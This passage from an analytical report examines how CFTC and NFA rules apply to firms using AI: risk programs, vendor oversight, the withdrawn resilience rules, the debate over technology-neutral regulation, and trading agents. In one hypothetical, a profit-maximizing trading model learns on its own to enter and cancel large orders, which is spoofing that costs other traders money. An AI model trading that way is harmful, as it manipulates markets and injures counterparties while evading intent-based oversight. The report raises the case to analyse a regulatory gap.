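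Two further rules require a formal risk management program. Regulation 1.11 applies to futures brokers that accept customers' money. Staff cite Part 1 of the rules, which includes this regulation, but don't single it out. Regulation 23.600 applies to swap dealers, and staff don't mention it. Both require written policies, a risk unit independent of the business side and a test of the program at least once a year. The broker's program must cover technological risk and the risk of mishandling segregated funds. The dealer's program must provide for secure and reliable systems, with safeguards to find and correct faults.

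A firm that relies on AI would therefore need to include it in the program, decide how much error it will tolerate, and have someone outside the trading desk who can challenge the results. Both rules also call for policies on testing and supervising automated trading programs, which would include AI agents that trade on their own.

These duties leave firms more room than the system safeguards that bind exchanges and clearinghouses.

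| | Exchanges and clearinghouses | Registrants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for automated systems | Generally accepted standards and best practices | No single standard; risk management programs for dealers and for brokers holding customers' money |
| Testing | Specified security and controls tests | Yearly test of the risk management program; separate validation of margin models |
| Advance notice of changes | Material changes to important systems | No general duty; 60 days for material changes to an approved margin model |
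| Outside suppliers | Safeguards and testing apply to outsourced systems | Mainly NFA guidance |

Neither of the two risk management rules applies to pool operators, trading advisors and introducing brokers. Their obligations come mainly from the general duty to supervise and the NFA's rules.

### When the AI comes from a vendor

The NFA's own supervision rule, 2-9(a), requires members to "diligently supervise" their employees and agents, according to Law360's *Deficiency Trends in National Futures Association Exams*. An interpretive notice applies the rule to outsourcing. According to Ropes & Gray's *NFA to Require Asset Manager Members to Adopt Written Supervisory Framework* (2021), the notice took effect on 30 September 2021 and requires a written framework whenever a member outsources work needed to comply with NFA or CFTC rules. The notice would cover a vendor's AI that calculates margin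 or drafts account statements, but probably not a tool that summarizes the news for traders.

NFA's *Leadership Perspectives* (2023) describes the five parts of the framework, which an AI buyer could apply as follows:

- Before outsourcing, the firm assesses whether the job is suitable and what would happen to customers if the vendor failed.
- It investigates the vendor in proportion to the risk and signs a written agreement describing the service. For an AI model, it would want test results on its own kind of data.
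- It monitors the vendor's work. Checking that the service is online is not enough, because a model can be available all day and wrong.
- It plans for the end of the contract, including what happens to confidential data the vendor holds.
- It keeps records showing that it did all this.

Many AI products run on another company's model. Akin Gump's *New Outsourced Compliance Guidance* covers subcontractors and the firm's right to end the contract if the vendor's use of them changes materially. A firm could extend that right to cover a change of underlying model. Dechert's *NFA Institutes New Operational Requirements for Members* notes that firms in a larger group may handle vendors at group level if they cover all five areas.

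The framework can't prevent every failure. In January 2023 a cyberattack shut down ION Cleared Derivatives, which supplied trade processing software to futures brokers, and several of them struggled to process trades. The NFA acknowledged afterwards that vendors may fail even when members follow its guidance, and urged firms to plan for recovery.

### The withdrawn resilience rules

When the advisory came out, a pending CFTC proposal would have put brokers and dealers under rules much closer to the system safeguards. It would have required futures brokers, swap dealers and major swap participants to have an information security program, a vendor management program, and a business continuity and disaster recovery plan. It also included rules on testing and incident reporting. It did not cover pool operators or trading advisors.

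The Commission withdrew the proposal as of 8 September 2025. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency wanted to reconsider how the rules would fit with those of other regulators, since many of these firms belong to banking groups that already have such programs. Caroline Pham, then acting chairman, cast the only vote. Commissioner Johnson had called for reviving the proposal a few weeks before leaving the agency that month, but industry sources told Risk.net that the current administration was very unlikely to finish it (*CFTC operational resilience rules have ‘no chance’ of revival*). Any new attempt would require a new proposal.

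The withdrawal removes a proposed CFTC rule on vendors, but a broker using a vendor's model keeps all its existing duties. The NFA notice and the rules on supervision and risk management still apply. Swap dealers must also still follow the existing continuity rule, 23.603, which the proposal would have amended. If a vendor's model goes down overnight, the broker has no general duty under the CFTC's rules to report the outage itself, but it must immediately report any resulting shortfall in customers' money.

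## Whether existing rules are enough: the arguments over the advisory

Most people in the argument over the advisory accept that existing law applies to AI, but they disagree about whether it is enough. *Groups press CFTC on risks of AI in financial markets* (Powell, 2024) reported that, in replies to that year's request for comment, consumer groups warned that opaque models could make markets more volatile and harder to oversee, while trade associations urged the CFTC to hold back.

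### The case for technology-neutral rules

A technology-neutral rule governs conduct or results regardless of the technology a firm uses. Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, presented the advisory as typical of this approach, which he said balances market integrity with responsible innovation. He also called the advisory "a measured first step" and said staff would watch for AI risks that might merit new policy.

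The Futures Industry Association (FIA), its group for firms that trade their own money, and the exchange operators CME and Intercontinental Exchange made the argument at greater length in a joint letter in the CFTC comment file. They argued that the risk of AI depends on what it is used for. A model that transcribes phone calls might garble a record, but the same model could leave a dealer short of collateral if the dealer used it to calculate margin. They therefore wanted the CFTC to check whether the rules for each activity already cover the use of AI in it. The agency would then also not need to define AI, which they expected to be extremely difficult.

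They pointed to two examples from the CFTC's past. In 2015 the agency proposed Regulation Automated Trading, for which it had to define automated trading. It revised the proposal in 2016, then withdrew it in 2020 in favor of broad principles on the risks of electronic trading. And until 2017 its recordkeeping rules referred to microfiche, a miniature film that firms had long abandoned.

The microfiche example is a good argument against naming a technology in a rule that has to last. The automated trading episode is weaker evidence, because the definition wasn't the only problem. The Managed Funds Association's *Request for Comment on the Use of AI in CFTC-Regulated Markets* (2024) quotes the withdrawal notice, in which the Commission also decided not to make new classes of traders register or hand over source code without a subpoena. The CFTC could define AI without requiring anyone to hand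 over source code.

MFA also gave an example that counts against its own position. It argued that regulating specific tools would be contrary to the CFTC's mandate, but it approved of the more detailed guidance that the NFA adds to the CFTC's broad rules, including a notice on one specific technology, automated order-routing systems. If the industry can accept that notice, it could probably accept a short NFA notice on AI.

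The technology-neutral view was still popular when the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee first met on 20 August 2026. Lothian (2026) reports in *CFTC's New AI Playbook* that NFA chief executive Tom Sexton wanted regulation to stay "technology-agnostic" and warned against precautionary bans. He thought it should make no difference whether an order comes from a spreadsheet macro or an advanced generative model, and that the CFTC should be concerned only with identifying who is behind the order.

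Lothian found a firm consensus among the industry leaders present that regulators should focus on conduct and outcomes. This is not very surprising, given that Cooley's *CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* lists the participants as representatives of the crypto, traditional finance and technology industries, under a chairman who also runs FIA.

### The case that reminders fall short

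The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a nonprofit based in Minneapolis, gave the CFTC more specific reasons to worry. The most serious one in its *Request for Comment on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. Spoofers do this to mislead others about supply or demand. The CFTC has to prove the intent to cancel, because recklessness is not enough. IATP noted that proving intent was already very hard with ordinary algorithms, and cited a case that ended in a mistrial after the defense claimed that the software had merely malfunctioned.

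AI could make intent even harder to prove. Suppose a fund has a model trade wheat futures for maximum profit. By trial and error, the model learns that the price rises when it enters a large buy order and cancels it a second later, so it does this before selling. Other traders lose money just as if a person had spoofed them, but nobody at the fund intended to cancel those orders. The ban on spoofing is technology-neutral, but it requires intent, which may be impossible to establish in such a case.

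Without proof that anyone meant to spoof, the CFTC could still bring a supervision case against a registered fund manager. It could also use Rule 180.1, its general rule against fraud and manipulation, which covers reckless conduct. If these options proved too weak, the Commission could ask Congress to extend the ban on spoofing to reckless trading, and the wording would not need to mention AI.

IATP also argued that yearly tests of a broker's or dealer's risk program cannot keep up with a model that learns continuously. A model that retrains after every trading day changes about 250 times between annual tests. But a year is only the longest gap the rules allow, and the margin rules already require swap dealers to validate their margin models on an ongoing basis. The CFTC could improve on annual testing by requiring the same for other important models, again without singling out AI.

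Public Citizen, a consumer group, focused on models that nobody can explain. Its letter in the CFTC file cites the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell 600 points and recovered within twenty minutes. Public Citizen wrote that fourteen years later there was still no authoritative account of the role of high-speed trading programs. It wanted firms that trade with AI to be able to explain how their data led to their trades, and it wanted the same inputs to always produce identical outputs.

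Requiring identical outputs is a strict test, because many generative models include randomness by design and a retrained model may give a different answer. But a firm can often reproduce a past decision if it has saved the model version, the inputs and any random numbers used. A duty to keep those records would help investigators a good deal, although they still would not know why the model produced a given output.

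Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, went further in its letter to the CFTC, calling for explicit standards that include mandatory testing before launch, continuous monitoring, and openness with regulators and clients when something goes wrong. It also supported the broad definition of AI that staff later used in the advisory. Under that definition, the new duties would extend to old statistical models unless the CFTC narrowed the definition or listed the uses that require testing.

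### Commissioner Johnson's proposals

Commissioner Kristin Johnson took a position between the two camps. Johnson (2024), in *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel*, expected that the CFTC would probably need both existing regulations and new rules tailored to AI. When the advisory came out, Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, welcomed it as an important step and agreed that firms' obligations are technology-neutral. But she also wanted the CFTC to do the following at once:

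- create a task force on AI fraud;
- raise civil penalties for people who use AI to defraud investors;
- collect more information on how firms use AI;
- help set up a joint AI task force with other financial regulators.

Only the higher penalties would treat AI differently from other technology. Johnson wanted them to deter fraud, because generative AI gives swindlers a cheap way to produce deepfakes that promote fake investments. Existing law can be used against this kind of fraud. She cited a December 2023 case in which a federal court ordered an unregistered trading advisor, its manager and a fund to pay more than $2.8 million. The CFTC's complaint had alleged, among other things, that the defendants misled people about their use of AI.

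A penalty for using AI could also miss some of the worst offenders. Public Citizen described a Bitcoin scheme that defrauded some 23,000 people with talk of AI trading, although little trading took place. If AI was only a sales pitch, the organizers might not count as having used it. Penalties that rise with the number of victims would apply to a fraud of that size whether or not it used AI.

Her proposal to gather information is more promising. The CFTC can hardly judge where its rules fall short without knowing what firms do with AI. This is also one of the few points on which the camps agree. The FIA group had asked the agency to keep collecting information from industry, academics and the public.

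### Did the advisory tell firms anything new?

Lawyers who reviewed the advisory were not very impressed with it. Latham & Watkins and K&L Gates both told clients that it creates no new obligations. The summary of Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Advisory Cautions Firms to Remain Compliant When Deploying AI* describes it as breaking "little new ground". A commentary on the legal news site JD Supra predicted that readers hoping for a lot of specific guidance would find it "underwhelming", but said there was some value in a reminder that regulators were following the technology. K&L Gates still advised firms to take the staff's expectations seriously, and said that even market participants not registered with the CFTC should consider assessing the risks of their AI.

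They are right about the law, but a few sentences in the advisory give some firms guidance that the rules had not. The most useful is the call for every firm to assess its AI risks. Exchanges, clearinghouses and swap dealers learn little from it because they already have to run risk programs. But for pool operators, trading advisors and introducing brokers, which no CFTC rule requires to run such programs, it is the clearest sign of what staff think diligent supervision of AI includes.

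The advisory's sentence on AI that helps swap dealers collect initial margin also adds a little. If the AI calculates margin, CFTC staff are only repeating the existing duty to validate the model. But if it only sends margin calls and follows up on late payments, the duty to test it comes from general risk management rules, and staff have made that duty more explicit.

The mention of examinations tells firms something about staff's plans but adds nothing to their duties.

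Staff remind clearinghouses to give "prompt advance notice" of system changes. The regulation's word is "timely", and the difference looks like loose drafting. The advisory does not warn against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating one's use of AI, although Johnson wrote that it does. The closest it comes is a footnote about a separate notice to the public on AI scams.

### Trading agents

A trading agent is an AI system that chooses and executes transactions for a user with little or no human intervention. It replaces the final human decision, or at least moves it earlier, to when a person switches the agent on and sets its limits. MFA's 2024 description of AI as "merely a tool" that should not replace that decision is therefore hard to apply to trading agents.

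CFTC Chairman Michael Selig has shown more interest in new AI rules than one might expect from the industry's comments. In May, Corso (2026) reported in *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* that the agency might introduce regulations on how exchanges and other regulated entities use AI. According to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, Selig expected a wave of tools that let people develop trading strategies and seek financial advice by chatting with a model, and said that algorithms for trading or advice would need guardrails.

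The CFTC set up an Innovation Task Force in March 2026 to work on AI, crypto assets and prediction markets. In September the CFTC (2026) announced that the task force would hold a series of public forums, starting on 28 October with one on AI and "agentic finance". According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), one of the forum's two sessions was to cover which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent acts on a market participant's behalf. The agenda included no regulatory decision. Selig, who was due to give the keynote, asked the industry for its views. He promised a "grounded" approach that would also take account of the risks, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

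The answer to the agenda's question depends on who uses the agent and who built it. The table applies the advisory and its underlying rules to four situations.

| Situation | What is settled | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| A swap dealer trades through an agent | The dealer must follow the same rules as before, even if a vendor built the agent | How much freedom the dealer may give it |
| A flour miller uses an agent to trade for its own account | The miller's broker and the exchange keep their usual duties | What the broker should ask about the agent |
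| A software company sells agents to the public | The advisory does not cover the company unless it is registered | Whether it must register, and who pays for its agents' mistakes |
| Many firms use similar agents | Each firm answers for its own conduct | Who watches their combined effect |

Some developers may already have to register as commodity trading advisors, the category for people who advise others on derivatives trades for pay or profit. The category covers advice given through electronic media, but the rules exempt many advisors who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor their advice. A developer whose agent studies the miller's wheat stocks and buys futures to match would have trouble qualifying for that exemption. A company that sells programmers a kit for building their own agents has a better case for staying unregistered. To require developers who are not advisors to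 register, the CFTC would have to depart from its 2020 decision not to seek new classes of registrants for automated trading.

It is also unclear who should pay for an agent's mistakes. If the miller's agent misreads a crop report and loses $50,000, the broker may have done nothing wrong by passing on a valid order, and the developer's contract may exclude liability. The advisory doesn't settle this because it covers regulated firms' compliance duties, not losses between a customer and a software company. Before buying an agent, a large broker can test it and negotiate the contract, but a miller probably can't do either.

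Identifying who is behind an order, as Sexton emphasizes, would help in many of these cases. An exchange that finds a suspicious order needs to know whose it is, and traders should not be able to hide behind an agent. It would be useful to record both the person the agent trades for and the company that controls the agent, since one company might run agents for thousands of customers.

Identification would not prevent a crash caused by many agents acting alike. Better Markets warned that similar AI strategies could amplify shocks, and Public Citizen warned that firms that depend on the same few suppliers could make the same trades. Imagine 40 funds that use agents built on one model. Each fund limits its agent to selling 500 contracts at a time, which is safe on its own. Bad news then leads all 40 agents to sell 500 contracts at once, but the market has buyers for only 5,000 of the 20,000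 contracts. The exchange can identify every seller, and none has exceeded its limit.

Existing rules help in part, because exchanges must guard against disruption and can pause trading when prices fall too fast. But a pause comes only after the selling has begun. To see the danger earlier, the CFTC would need to know how many firms rely on the same model.

IATP doubted that disclosure of AI vendors would be useful during a disruption unless the vendors also registered and disclosed their methods. That may be true during a crash, but a list of each firm's critical suppliers could show beforehand, for example, that 40 funds depended on one company. The list wouldn't settle whether the funds would trade alike, because funds can give the same model different instructions, and models from different companies may still behave alike. But it would cost much less than registering every AI developer,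 and a rule covering all critical suppliers wouldn't need to define AI.

### The advisory's status and the CFTC's staffing

It is unclear whether staff still stand behind the advisory. Neither the CFTC's September announcement of the forums nor Cooley's account of the August meeting mentions its withdrawal or replacement, but staff can withdraw a letter as informally as they issued it. A firm that wants to rely on the advisory should first check its status among the staff letters on the CFTC's website. A withdrawal would matter most to pool operators and other registrants with few written rules on technology, because they would have no current statement of what staff expect.

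Broad rules also need examiners to apply them. *Michael Selig Says CFTC Will Use AI To Filter Crypto Applications* (Basu, 2026) reported in April that, according to Selig, AI was helping the CFTC manage staffing cuts while investigations increased. The agency was also building AI tools to review crypto filings and screen out weak applications.

Staffing cuts probably hurt a technology-neutral approach more than a detailed one. An examiner can quickly check whether a dealer gave 60 days' notice of a change to its margin model. It takes much more time and expertise to decide whether an exchange followed "generally accepted standards" for a kind of AI system that few have used before. Software can help sort documents, but someone still has to question the firm's engineers and judge their answers. Both Johnson and Better Markets had asked for more resources for this kind of work in 2024. Hiring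 would be hard even with a larger budget because, as Public Citizen pointed out, firms may pay their model experts several times what government employees earn.
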